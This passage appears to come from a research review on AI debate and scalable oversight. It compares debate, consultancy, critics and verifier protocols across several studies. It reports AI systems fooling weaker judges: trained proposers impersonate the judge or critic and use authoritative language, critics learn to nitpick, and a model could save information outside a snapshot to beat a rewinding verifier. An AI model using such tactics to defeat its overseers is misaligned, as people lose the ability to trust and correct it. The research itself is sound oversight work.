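In both studies, the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time, which lowers the judge's accuracy even if the judge's ability stays the same. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge accepts 90% of whatever the model argues, right or wrong. If experimenters assign the model equal numbers of right and wrong answers (assigned consultancy), the judge accepts 45 of the 50 right ones and rejects 5 of the 50 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 50%. If the model argues for its own answers (open consultancy), the same judge accepts 72 of the 80 right ones and rejects 2 of the 20 wrong ones, for 74%. A debate with 70% accuracy would therefore score 20 points higher than assigned consultancy but 4 points lower than open consultancy.

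An assigned consultant is still a reasonable stand-in for a model that deceives its supervisor. When it stands in for a model that is only sometimes mistaken, it adds errors that the model would not have made.

Kenton and colleagues found that the judge in open consultancy was equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, like the judge in the example. Open consultancy's accuracy can hide this weakness. Training on such verdicts would reinforce the model's mistakes along with its correct answers. In open debate, the judge followed the model's choice less often, and so was slightly less accurate when the model was right and much more accurate when the model was wrong.

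Whether that trade raises overall accuracy depends on how often the model errs. If an opponent makes the judge reject 5% more of the right answers and 25% more of the wrong ones, accuracy rises only if more than one answer in six is wrong. A developer might accept the trade at a lower error rate, because accepting a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one.

### Showing the judge only the answer

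The judges in these experiments always chose between two ready-made answers, one of which was correct. In actual use, a model writes its own answer, and every answer the judge sees may be wrong. Elasky and Nakasako tested this situation in a 2026 study that preceded the one with Goyal. They used programming tasks with automatic tests and ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from examples of colored grids. GPT-5-nano judged arguments by the stronger GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged arguments by Qwen3-8B.

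All participants chose their own positions, and the judge could rule that both were right or both were wrong. In half of the debates, two models each proposed a solution and then debated the two solutions. In the other half, one model proposed a solution and a critic responded. The matching consultancies had speeches but no interaction. In other conditions, the judge saw only the solutions.

Debate did worse than the matching consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. With two proposers, it did worse in six conditions and tied in two. With a proposer and a critic, which is the closest test of what a critic adds, it did worse in five, tied in two and did better in one.

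Removing all the speeches left the judge's accuracy the same or improved it in nearly every condition. On the programming tasks, the judge was significantly more accurate with the solutions alone than with either form of debate. Elasky and Nakasako found that the judge benefited from seeing a stronger model's solution, but they measured no further benefit from the arguments about it.

Elasky and Nakasako trace the harm to judges who endorse plausible arguments too readily. In the programming tasks with two GPT-5-mini proposers, the judge endorsed wrong solutions 30% of the time when it saw only the solutions, 39% of the time after consultancy and 90% of the time after debate. When both solutions were wrong, its verdict was correct 62% of the time under consultancy and 11% under debate. They suggest that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that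 one of them must be right.

Consultancy changed 4.6% of the individual verdicts the judge gave when it saw the solutions alone, while debate changed 21%. Of the changes under debate, 76% reduced accuracy, so in every 100 verdicts the debate speeches made about 16 worse and at most about five better.

This is good evidence that the speeches misled the judge, but it does not establish why. Preliminary data suggested that judges tended to declare both solutions correct, which would cause the most errors when both were wrong. The 90% figure also comes from a small part of the data, because both GPT-5-mini proposers were right in 82% of the programming rounds. Benchmark errors could matter a great deal in the remaining rounds, since a faulty test can make a correct program count as wrong. Elasky and Nakasako had found broken tests in 171 of the original 1,140 tasks and ambiguous instructions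 in 208. Their repairs raised judge accuracy by 20 to 25 points, more than most of the differences between debate and consultancy.

Debate beat consultancy in only one case, on the puzzles with a single GPT-5-mini proposer, when each debater wrote four versions of a speech and used the highest-scoring one. This selection raised accuracy under debate from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy under consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. On the programming tasks with one proposer, the same selection favored consultancy by about two points. Elasky and Nakasako see a hint that training could help debate more than consultancy, but they call this speculative.

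The follow-up study by Elasky and colleagues, with Goyal, gave a more favorable result. It compared proposer-critic debate with open consultancy, using mostly more capable models. The critic raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points in three of five debater-judge pairings, although a simpler prompt halved the gain in one of them. The critic made no measurable difference in the other two. Where the critic helped, judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often than they did without it, and rejected right answers about as often.

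A critic therefore reduced the same kind of error that debate had increased in the earlier study. The format explains part of this difference, since two proposers each defend a solution and neither is assigned to argue that both are wrong. It cannot explain all of it, because proposer-critic debate also lost most of its comparisons in the earlier study. Elasky and colleagues attribute the differing results among their own pairings mainly to whether the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers.

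### An opponent that can concede

A developer could also keep the second system but stop asking it to win. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a method based on human mediation.

1. Two consultants answer the same question separately, and each gives an argument.
2. Each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, meaning the premise, inference or smaller question that produces the disagreement.
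3. Each updates its confidence and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree or run out of turns. The judge then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

In the debates used for comparison, neither consultant could change its answer, so the judge always had to settle a dispute. Jiang and colleagues tested both methods on three sets of expert-level questions (GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam), focusing on judges much weaker than the consultants. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with Disagreement Resolution and 49.2% with debate. In some conditions the difference reached 27.5 points.

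The comparison covers only questions on which the consultants initially disagreed and one of them was right. A judge who picked one of their two answers at random would score 50%, so on average these debates did not help the judges.

Disagreement Resolution can do better than that even if the judge doesn't improve. Suppose that out of 100 disputes, the consultants come to agree on the right answer in 50 and on the wrong answer in 26, and remain divided in 24. A judge who accepts every agreement and guesses on the rest would be right 62 times. The same judge would be right 50 times if the consultants could never change their answers. The whole gain would come from the stronger models settling the question between themselves. Jiang and colleagues prove that when most exchanges end in agreement, accuracy depends mainly on the consultants and only weakly on the judge.

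This makes the method closer to peer discussion than to judged debate. It may well produce better answers, but a judge who accepts nearly every agreement will rarely catch a wrong one. The experiment also leaves out cases where both consultants start with wrong answers, and debate misled Elasky and Nakasako's judges most in those cases. A developer could not leave them out, because doing so requires knowing the right answers.

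Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants in Disagreement Resolution are honest. If one is dishonest, Disagreement Resolution seems more vulnerable than debate, although they consider the two similarly vulnerable. A dishonest debater must persuade the judge while its opponent keeps objecting, but a dishonest consultant can also persuade its honest partner to give in, and then the judge sees no disagreement.

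They also prove that their method does at least as well as debate when the judge is weak enough, provided that both consultants are reasonably well calibrated. The result also requires that the consultants' confidence be a reasonable guide to the truth, because the calibration score compares a consultant's confidence in the correct answer with whether it gives that answer. A consultant that has no confidence in the correct answer and always gives the wrong one would get a perfect score.

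### Letting the judge play the opponent

In the theory of debate, the honest opponent follows a strategy that the proof specifies, so a judge with enough time could carry it out without a second debater. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) works out what this would require. The paper is mainly about checking an AI system's output without revealing confidential data behind it, such as medical records. It shows how to turn a two-sided debate into a protocol with one prover in order to extend an impossibility result to debate.

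Suppose Alice makes a claim and Bob challenges it. If the claim is true, an honest Alice convinces the judge against any opponent, including one who follows Bob's honest strategy. If the claim is false, Bob's honest strategy defeats any dishonest Alice. The judge can therefore run that strategy as a program, send its messages to Alice, and decide as before. Alice is then the only outside participant, and the protocol is as reliable as the original debate.

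This works only when the honest Bob is efficient, meaning that he runs in polynomial time. He does in doubly-efficient debate, but not in the construction where he may have to run a quadrillion steps to find an error.

The judge now has to do Bob's work, which came to about twenty million operations in the earlier million-step example. The judge must also put Bob's questions to any oracle, the theorists' term for an outside source of answers such as a human rater, a laboratory test or a database. In a review of caffeine studies, for instance, the judge would have to obtain every human judgment that Bob had used. In these theorems, the opponent does the most demanding checking for the judge, but this requires assuming that one of the two debaters is honest.

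Removing the opposing debater leaves a single prover, and Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover protocol can keep the judge's work small for every computation that consults an oracle. Any replacement for that debater must therefore rely on some other assumption.

Chiesa and colleagues suggest having every human rater digitally sign each judgment, so that Alice cannot invent one. She can then prove that she holds a complete record of signed answers leading to her conclusion, and the judge can check this proof without asking the raters any of the questions again. The judge has to trust the signers and a standard cryptographic assumption about hash functions. Alice must still collect all the answers first, so when the oracle is a group of people, signatures save time for the judge but not for the raters.

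### Rewinding a single prover

Another approach limits the kind of computation Alice may use. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) constructs single-prover protocols for robust computations, whose output stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. It gives a separate protocol for oracles that behave like low-degree polynomials, but human judgment has no obvious structure of that kind.

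Random checks are effective when a conclusion is robust to errors in the human judgments behind it. Suppose it would still hold if up to a tenth of those judgments were wrong. If Alice's conclusion is false, more than a tenth of the judgments she reports must be wrong, and 44 random checks would miss all of them less than 1% of the time. The number of checks needed is the same for a thousand judgments as for a billion. Requiring this robustness excludes arguments that need every step to be correct, as prover-estimator debate also does.

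For the checks to work, Alice must settle all her answers before she learns which ones the verifier will examine. A list of a billion answers is too long to send, but if the verifier asks for them one at a time, she can adjust later answers to fit earlier ones. Ordinary proof systems prevent this with cryptography. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the verifier's control over the machine that runs Alice, who is a model.

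The verifier saves a snapshot of the model once Alice has settled her answers, asks her for one of them, restores the snapshot, and asks for another. The restored model has no memory of the earlier question. Cross-examination similarly relies on a copy, but here the verifier needs only one model and asks the questions itself. The verifier also checks an encoded record of the computation in a few places to confirm that Alice's answers would lead to the conclusion she claims.

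In the basic version, a dishonest Alice succeeds at most a third of the time. Five independent runs reduce this limit to 1 in 243. Both limits hold however much computing power she has, so a developer could replace her with any stronger model without weakening the guarantee. After a one-time preparation step, the verifier's work depends mainly on the length of the input and output and on how robust the computation is.

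The guarantee fails if Alice can store information outside the snapshot. A model with network access could save information about the first question on another server and read it after being restored. The verifier must therefore capture everything that could influence her next answer, including her source of random numbers. Guan and colleagues also assume that saving and restoring the model requires no resources, although the protocol restores it before every query and each restoration of a large model would take time.

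An experiment with images of handwritten digits, based on one in the original debate proposal, measured how many queries and how much time the protocol needed. The oracle was a classifier that guesses a digit from six visible pixels and is right 59.4% of the time. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from the same image and reported whether most of the guesses matched a proposed digit. As the number of sets grew from 256 to about 67 million, the verifier's median number of queries stayed between 74 and 80, and its chance of accepting a false result stayed below one in a trillion. At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth of the time needed to run the computation directly, while the prover took about 60 times as long.

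The test shows that the protocol runs, but not that it is needed. Guan and colleagues chose images whose results were robust, and they note that the verifier could have estimated such a majority without a prover by sampling about as many sets of pixels. The protocol becomes useful when the computation does more with the answers than take a majority, or when earlier answers determine later questions.

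Human oracles are also a problem, because the oracle is a fixed function in the theory and the verifier rejects if even one sampled answer is wrong. If an honest Alice predicts human judgments instead of collecting them, and each prediction has an independent 99% chance of being right, she would pass 76 checks only 47% of the time.

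## Replacing a debater with a stronger or weaker one

Michael and colleagues predicted that debate's advantage over consultancy would grow as debaters became more skilled. Researchers have since tested this by changing a debater's strength while keeping the rules the same. They can do this without training by using a different model, or by having the same model write several arguments and submit the best one.

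### Ratings from cross-play

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in the same kind of reading task, where the judge cannot see the story. A tool marked quotations that matched the text, so debaters could not pass off invented ones as real.

Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters from four models, the strongest being GPT-4-Turbo. Some debaters used best-of-N sampling, writing several arguments and submitting the one that another model scored as most persuasive. Others revised a draft in response to criticism. Each debater played four cross-play matches, arguing both sides of every question. From the results, Khan and colleagues calculated an overall Elo rating for each debater and separate ratings for arguing for correct and incorrect answers. The overall rating depends only on who won, so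 a developer could calculate it without knowing the right answers.

Khan and colleagues found that debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and that this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on new questions, and the judge was right more often when the debater was more persuasive. With the best debaters, AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60%.

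These ratings can also suggest what would happen if a developer replaced only one debater. Suppose a weak model is rated 50 when arguing for correct answers and 0 when arguing for incorrect ones, while a strong model is rated 300 and 150. These numbers are invented, but the formula is the one Khan and colleagues used.

| Debater with the correct answer | Debater with the incorrect answer | Judge accuracy |
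|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 57% |
| Strong | Strong | 70% |
| Strong | Weak | 85% |
| Weak | Strong | 36% |

Upgrading both debaters helps here because the strong model benefits more from having the correct answer. Upgrading only the debater with the incorrect answer makes the judge less accurate than guessing. If a developer doesn't know which side is right and upgrades one at random, the judge's accuracy averages about 60%. The finding that persuasive debaters help the judge therefore applies when both debaters improve together, and is no reason to expect the same from improving only one.

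In consultancy, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. With the best consultants, an AI judge was right only 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it believed every assigned consultant. Julian Michael, who worked on a follow-up study, said in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the AI judge in the earlier work had believed the consultant about 90% of the time. If so, an accuracy of 54% means it accepted about 94% of the correct answers and 86% of the incorrect ones. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that training models to win debates also raised judge accuracy, while training consultants to persuade did not.

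Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges had decided wrongly. The most common cause of these errors was a weak case from the debater arguing for the correct answer, usually because it had chosen poor quotations. A stronger debater can fix this by finding better quotations. Khan and colleagues also caution that earlier training had inclined their models towards honesty, so the results might not hold for a deceptive model.

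### Debaters far stronger than the judge

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measures how the outcome of oversight depends on the difference in ability between the overseer, called the Guard, and the system trying to get past it, called the Houdini. In the paper's debate game, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. The debaters argue for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge decides without seeing the source article.

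Engels and colleagues used 13 models and 20 questions from each of four datasets. They gave every model one Elo rating for its results as a judge and another for its results as a debater. They then compared these ratings with the models' Chatbot Arena ratings, which they treated as a measure of general ability. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

They expected the relationship to have three parts. Below some level of general ability g₁, a model cannot perform the role at all and its role rating stays at a minimum. Between g₁ and g₂, the role rating rises in a straight line. Above g₂, further general ability makes no difference, as with two perfect players of tic-tac-toe, who always draw. If E₁ is the minimum rating and α is the slope, then

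- E(g) = E₁ when g ≤ g₁
- E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g₁ < g < g₂
- E(g) = E₁ + α(g₂ − g₁) when g ≥ g₂

Engels and colleagues call this curve a double ReLU, after a function common in neural networks. They fitted a simpler version where one of the flat parts did not appear in the data.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, models with more general ability were better judges but no better at convincing the judge of a wrong answer. The pattern was similar on a reading task and a logic task, while on a fourth dataset neither the judges' nor the debaters' ratings changed much. Engels and colleagues had expected the debaters' ratings to stay flat as general ability increased, because if both opposing debaters improve, the stronger deception meets a stronger rebuttal.

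This result is encouraging but weaker than the one Khan and colleagues found, since stronger debaters neither harmed nor helped the judge. With only 20 questions in each dataset, a modest trend in either direction could go unnoticed. The experiment also changed both debaters together, so it cannot show what would happen if a stronger liar faced a weaker honest opponent.

Engels and colleagues also tested a game with no opposing expert, in which an attacker model hides a flaw in a program and an inspector model examines the code. The attacker's rating rose steeply with general ability, while the inspector's hardly rose. Stronger attackers were no better at hiding flaws, but they won more often because more of their altered programs worked as intended. The result therefore does not show that an opposing debater protects the judge.

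### Chains of overseers

If a judge is too weak to oversee a very capable model directly, it could oversee a slightly stronger model, which would then judge a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every link has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p comes from the Elo formula, using the judge's rating at that link and the rating of the debaters it faces. The models are equally spaced in general ability.

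Suppose a model's debater and judge ratings each rise by one point for each point of general ability. The first judge has a judge rating of 0, and the target model, which is 400 points more capable, has a debater rating of 100. Direct oversight succeeds 36% of the time. Adding a model halfway between them, with a debater rating of −100 and a judge rating of 200, creates a chain of two links. Each link succeeds 64% of the time, and the chain succeeds 41% of the time. With four links, each succeeds 76% of the time but the chain only 33%, so the best chain in this example has two links.

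An intermediate model helps only if it is easier to oversee than the target. In the debate game, the debaters' ratings hardly depended on their general ability. This helps a judge who faces them directly, but it leaves little for a chain of intermediate models to improve. If the ratings did not depend on general ability at all, overseeing the first intermediate model would be as hard as overseeing the target directly, and each further step would add another chance of failure. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in that case.

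For a gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimate that the best chain succeeds 51.7% of the time in debate and 10.0% of the time in the code inspection game. These figures are not comparable, because a judge who guesses wins half of all debates, only 1.7 percentage points less than the best chain, while random play almost never wins the code inspection game.

The estimate also extends the fitted lines beyond the data, to a gap of 400 points on Chatbot Arena, although the weakest and strongest debaters tested were only 274 points apart. It assumes that the lines stay straight and that failures at different links are independent. It also assumes that a model can be trusted as a judge once the previous judge has succeeded against it, but getting the right answer from a debate does not show that the debater will judge honestly.

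### When a stronger critic helps

Elasky and colleagues compared proposer-critic debate with open consultancy. The judge saw the whole task, so a stronger critic could not help by revealing text hidden from the judge. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and the same model served as proposer and critic in each of the five pairings.

| Debater / judge | Task | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Gain from the critic in macro-F1 points (95% interval) | Judge did its own checking (consultancy → debate) |
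|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% → 53% |

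The difference in solving ability between debater and judge does not explain which pairings gained. The first Qwen debater solved 8.5 percentage points more of the programming problems than its judge, and the gpt-oss debater solved 8.7 points more, but only the first of these pairings benefited from a critic. Being better at checking answers than at producing them does not explain the gains either, because this was true of all five debaters, including the two whose judges gained nothing.

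Elasky and colleagues propose a two-part condition. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer, and the judge must check the critic's objection instead of summarizing it as testimony. The critic was slightly worse than the judge at classifying answers in the gpt-oss pairing, and only 0.7 points better in the smaller Qwen pairing. Those two judges also checked less on their own once a critic had spoken. The last column of the table comes from a review of sampled transcripts and covers only cases where the judge's verdict was correct.

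The first part of the condition, that the critic classifies answers better than the judge, is easier to believe than the second, that the judge checks what the critic says. A judge has little to learn from a critic that classifies answers no better than the judge does, even if the judge checks its claims carefully. Both parts failed in the same two pairings, so no pairing combined a good critic with a judge that did not check its claims.

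A forum post about the same work, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), gives further reason for doubt. In the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because critics make more mistakes on harder questions, but Elasky et al. conclude that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's view. In the pairings that gained, the judge's macro-F1 also came within three points of the critic's, as it would if the judge were copying. A judge that works through an example and then sides with the critic anyway would count as checking in the table. If judges do mostly copy, replacing an honest critic with a dishonest one of the same ability could turn much of the gain into a loss.

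Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the pairings that gained, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it read the full debate or only the answer and the critic's opening statement. Rebuttals guard against false objections, but these critics rarely raised any and mostly erred by failing to object to wrong answers. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a proposer would need a rebuttal against a critic that invents flaws. It also measured only the accuracy of verdicts, and Elasky and colleagues note that rebuttals could still be useful in training.

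A critic's value also depends on the judge. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model and kept the transcripts the same, macro-F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.805 under consultancy but only from 0.833 to 0.837 under debate. The critic's contribution therefore fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. A developer who upgrades the judge without upgrading the critic may find that the critic adds little.

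Elasky and colleagues present their condition as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. There are ten ways to choose two pairings from five, so an irrelevant trait that split them three and two would have a one in ten chance of matching the results, and they considered several traits. The three pairings that gained were also the most capable, so it is hard to separate the proposed condition from general ability. The null results rule out only gains larger than about three to five points.

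The forum post adds three pairings on competition mathematics. The larger Qwen pairing gained again, from 0.535 under consultancy to 0.690 under debate. The gpt-oss pairing, which had gained nothing on code, went from 0.682 to 0.746. But its judge scored 0.750 when it saw the answer without any speeches. The consultant's explanations had lowered this judge's score and adding a critic only returned it to about the no-speech level, which a comparison of just debate and consultancy would not have shown.

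### Objections to the measure and the format

In the comments on the post, a researcher from the earlier zero-sum experiments objected that macro-F1 rewards judges for giving balanced verdicts, even random ones. Suppose half the answers are correct and two judges guess. One accepts half of all answers, and the other accepts 90%, as a judge under consultancy might. Both are right half the time, but the first has a macro-F1 of 0.50 and the second 0.40. (The comment puts the second figure at 0.18, which is a miscalculation, but the point stands.)

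Elasky and colleagues replied by calculating how much this effect could contribute. In the larger Qwen pairing on code, the judge accepted 79.0% of answers under debate and 86.4% under consultancy. Judges who accepted answers at random at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, while the measured difference was 14 points. They also recalculated the results with Youden's J, which adds the share of correct answers accepted to the share of wrong answers rejected and subtracts one, so that any judge who guesses scores zero on average. The gains were still significant in all five pairings they count as benefiting from debate, two of them on mathematics.

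The reply shows that the gain is real, but the gain is smaller when measured by plain accuracy. The larger Qwen pairing gained 7.6 percentage points in accuracy on code, about half its gain in macro-F1. The Gemini and Opus pairings each gained about 11 points on the puzzles. The reply also mistakenly says that the Opus judge always agreed with the consultant. That would give a macro-F1 of 0.378, but the post's table lists 0.615.

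The same commenter argued that letting the critic agree makes this a "scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate, and that scalable oversight needs tests of the latter. Elasky and colleagues accept the description. They chose the format to make the comparison with open consultancy fair. For future training, they propose a mixed scheme in which the two debaters compete for reward when they disagree, receive nothing when they agree on a correct answer, and both lose when they agree on a wrong one.

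Given this second objection, a developer can treat the study as good evidence that a more discerning critic can improve a weaker judge's verdicts when the critic is trying to be accurate, but not as evidence of what happens when a stronger critic is trying to win.

### Strengthening one side at a time

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment tested a critic that was trying to win. The researchers instructed it never to concede, even when the answer was correct. They could also strengthen the proposer and the critic separately, which the earlier experiments had not done.

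For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, gave the probability that the solution was right after reading each exchange. The researchers could then simulate a stronger critic by drawing n critiques from the pool and keeping the one that lowered this probability most. If the critiques are ranked from least to most damaging, the one with rank r out of N is selected with probability

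(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 critiques and n = 10, the most damaging one has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% in a random draw. The same method strengthens the proposer by favoring solutions that score well after the critic has replied. The measured outcome was the proposer's accuracy, meaning how often the selected solution was right. A judge could be wrong about many individual answers and still make better ones more likely to be selected.

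Strengthening the proposer against the judge alone led to judge hacking on programming problems, where the proposer won more often but was right less often. On ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic, without selecting its best critiques, removed the judge hacking on the programming problems and improved accuracy. Strengthening that critic brought no significant further gain.

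The averages hid some differences between questions. On five of the ten programming problems, a stronger critic did help, because it was more likely to produce a specific input on which the program failed. On one problem where no critique in the pool contained such an input, selecting the most damaging critique made the proposer less accurate.

One of the successful cases is less reassuring because the strong critique persuaded the judge with a wrong calculation. The task was to find the expected number of random steps needed to visit every point of a branching network, and the proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. For a network with two branches of one point each, the formula gives 6. A weak critique miscalculated the true answer as 6 and found no error, and the judge put the probability that the program was right at 59%. The strong critique gave the true answer as 4, and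 the judge's estimate fell to zero. The true answer is 5, since one step reaches the first endpoint and reaching the other takes four more on average. The strong critique was therefore right to reject the formula, but a critic could presumably get a correct program rejected with a similar error.

Rebuttals mattered more here than in the study by Elasky and colleagues, but the two experiments measured different things, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Rebuttals raised accuracy on the programming problems and the puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs written in the Lean language. The gains probably arose because a critic who must always attack will make false objections, which the proposer can then correct. Giving the proposer extra thinking equal in length to the added speeches did not match these gains, but it worked better than debate on the proofs.

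A follow-up in the comments tested whether extra critiques help because the strongest one is better or because there are more of them. Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques produced a large improvement. Picking the most damaging critique added little more, except on programming problems with rebuttals.

These results come from 28 questions, mostly chosen because Sonnet 4.6 often failed them, and the estimates become noisier as selection becomes stricter. The critic also had no private space to reason, so it often raised several supposed flaws before reaching a real one, which may have made the judge distrust it. The researchers suspect that a stronger critic might still help, but only on harder questions or once the proposer is strong enough to fool the judge despite an ordinary critic.

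## Training debaters: changed partners, frozen critics and weakened judges

Picking the most damaging of ten critiques changes what the judge reads without changing the critic. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so if a trick fools the judge once, the model can learn to use it repeatedly. Each debater also adapts to the participants it trains with, so replacing one of them changes what the others learn.

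Most of the evidence comes from experiments that Kenton and colleagues ran at Google DeepMind in 2026. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, slightly more than the debater could at the start, but the debater soon overtook it. An automatic answer checker measured accuracy, but the main runs did not use its results to train the debaters.

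### One training step

In the basic version, with one solution and one critique, a training step goes as follows.

1. Alice, the proposer, receives a problem, reasons in private, and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob, the critic, reads the problem and the solution but not Alice's private reasoning. He also reasons in private, then writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the exchange and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Her reward, r, is the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's reward is 1 − r.
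4. The training program subtracts a penalty if Bob exceeds his word limit. It gives either player −1 for failing to separate private reasoning from visible text.
5. The program adjusts the model to make the better-rewarded responses more likely. The judge stays the same.

Alice and Bob are one model with two prompts, so training in either role updates the same parameters. About half of each batch trains it as Alice and half as Bob. To assign credit to individual responses, the program varies one turn at a time. Suppose Bob writes four critiques of the same solution by Alice, and the judge gives Alice 8, 6, 6 and 4 of the eight votes. Bob then earns 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Google DeepMind's algorithm is proprietary, but a typical one compares each reward with the group's average, here 0.25, so the critique that earned 0.5 becomes more likely and the one that earned 0 becomes less likely.

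This calculation is the same whether or not Alice was right. If she was, training has strengthened a false objection. Telling Bob to be honest did not prevent this. Kenton and colleagues told one version of Bob to act as an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions, and told another to give the strongest evidence against every solution. The Honest Broker often conceded early in training but rarely by the end, and both versions learned to nitpick.

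The researchers tolerate this because they need Bob only for training. At deployment they keep only Alice's first answer, as Kenton and colleagues explain in a post about the work. Bob's false objections therefore do limited harm as long as Alice still gets a higher reward for correct solutions than for wrong ones. The invented numbers below show how this condition can hold or fail.

| Bob's effect on the judge | Votes for a correct solution | Votes for a wrong solution | Difference in Alice's reward |
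|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0.5 |
| His bluster costs Alice two votes every time | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0.5 |
| He wins almost every vote | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.125 |

If Alice always loses two votes to bluster, the judge rejects more correct solutions, but she still gains just as much from being right. If Bob wins almost every vote, she gains very little from being right, and chance variation among the eight votes could easily hide that gain.

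### Training without a critic

When Kenton and colleagues removed Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, she was inserting comments that impersonated the judge or Bob in about 90% of cases. She also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

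With Bob present, Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but she did not develop the other tricks. The judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy leveled off instead of falling. Her accuracy also peaked about two points higher than without Bob, which is the 45% recovery of the gap calculated earlier.

The share of the gap that debate recovered is less certain than the direction of the effect. The ceiling of 77.30% comes from a single run and has a lower 95% bound of 75.85%. If the true ceiling were at that bound, debate would have recovered 66% of the gap. If debate's peak were instead at its lower bound of 73.69%, it would have recovered only 23%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem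 as independent.

They consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two-point gain. Developers would use an AI judge mainly on tasks with no answer checker, where they could not see when accuracy peaked and so would not know when to stop training.

Part of this stability might come from slower learning. For debate, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions. Slower learning would delay hacking even if Bob's critiques were useless. It does not easily explain why debate reached a higher peak or why Alice stopped impersonating the judge.

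Other changes to the single-player setup did not help. When the judge compared two solutions and chose the better one, Alice learned to hack the judge faster. When Alice had to write numbered steps of limited length, accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly.

An earlier experiment by Arnesen and colleagues gives more detail on how an opponent changes what a model learns. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate reading-comprehension questions about stories the judge could not see. Each debater defended an assigned answer. The model debated copies of itself and wrote two versions of each speech. The researchers played out the rest of the debate after each version, then trained the model to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in the model's side. They separately trained consultants to persuade the same judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo they had fine-tuned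 on human verdicts.

This training made both the debater and the consultant more persuasive. The debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and judge accuracy rose by four percentage points. The judge sided with the consultant 36% of the time before the training and 50% afterward, but became no more accurate.

The debater also learned to include almost twice as many quoted words. The consultant used 70% fewer, but its results varied so much that this trend was barely significant. When Arnesen and colleagues replaced the judge with an untrained GPT-4o, the debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation for consultants was 0.51, which suggests that they had learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge they trained with.

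Rebuttals explain little of this, since the judge was right in 77% of debates and in 75% of cases where it instead read a one-sided speech for each answer, written independently. Most of the benefit during judging therefore came from seeing a case for each answer. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that training with both sides present also discourages rhetorical tricks, because an unsupported claim looks worse next to one backed by a quotation.

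### Critics that overpower the judge

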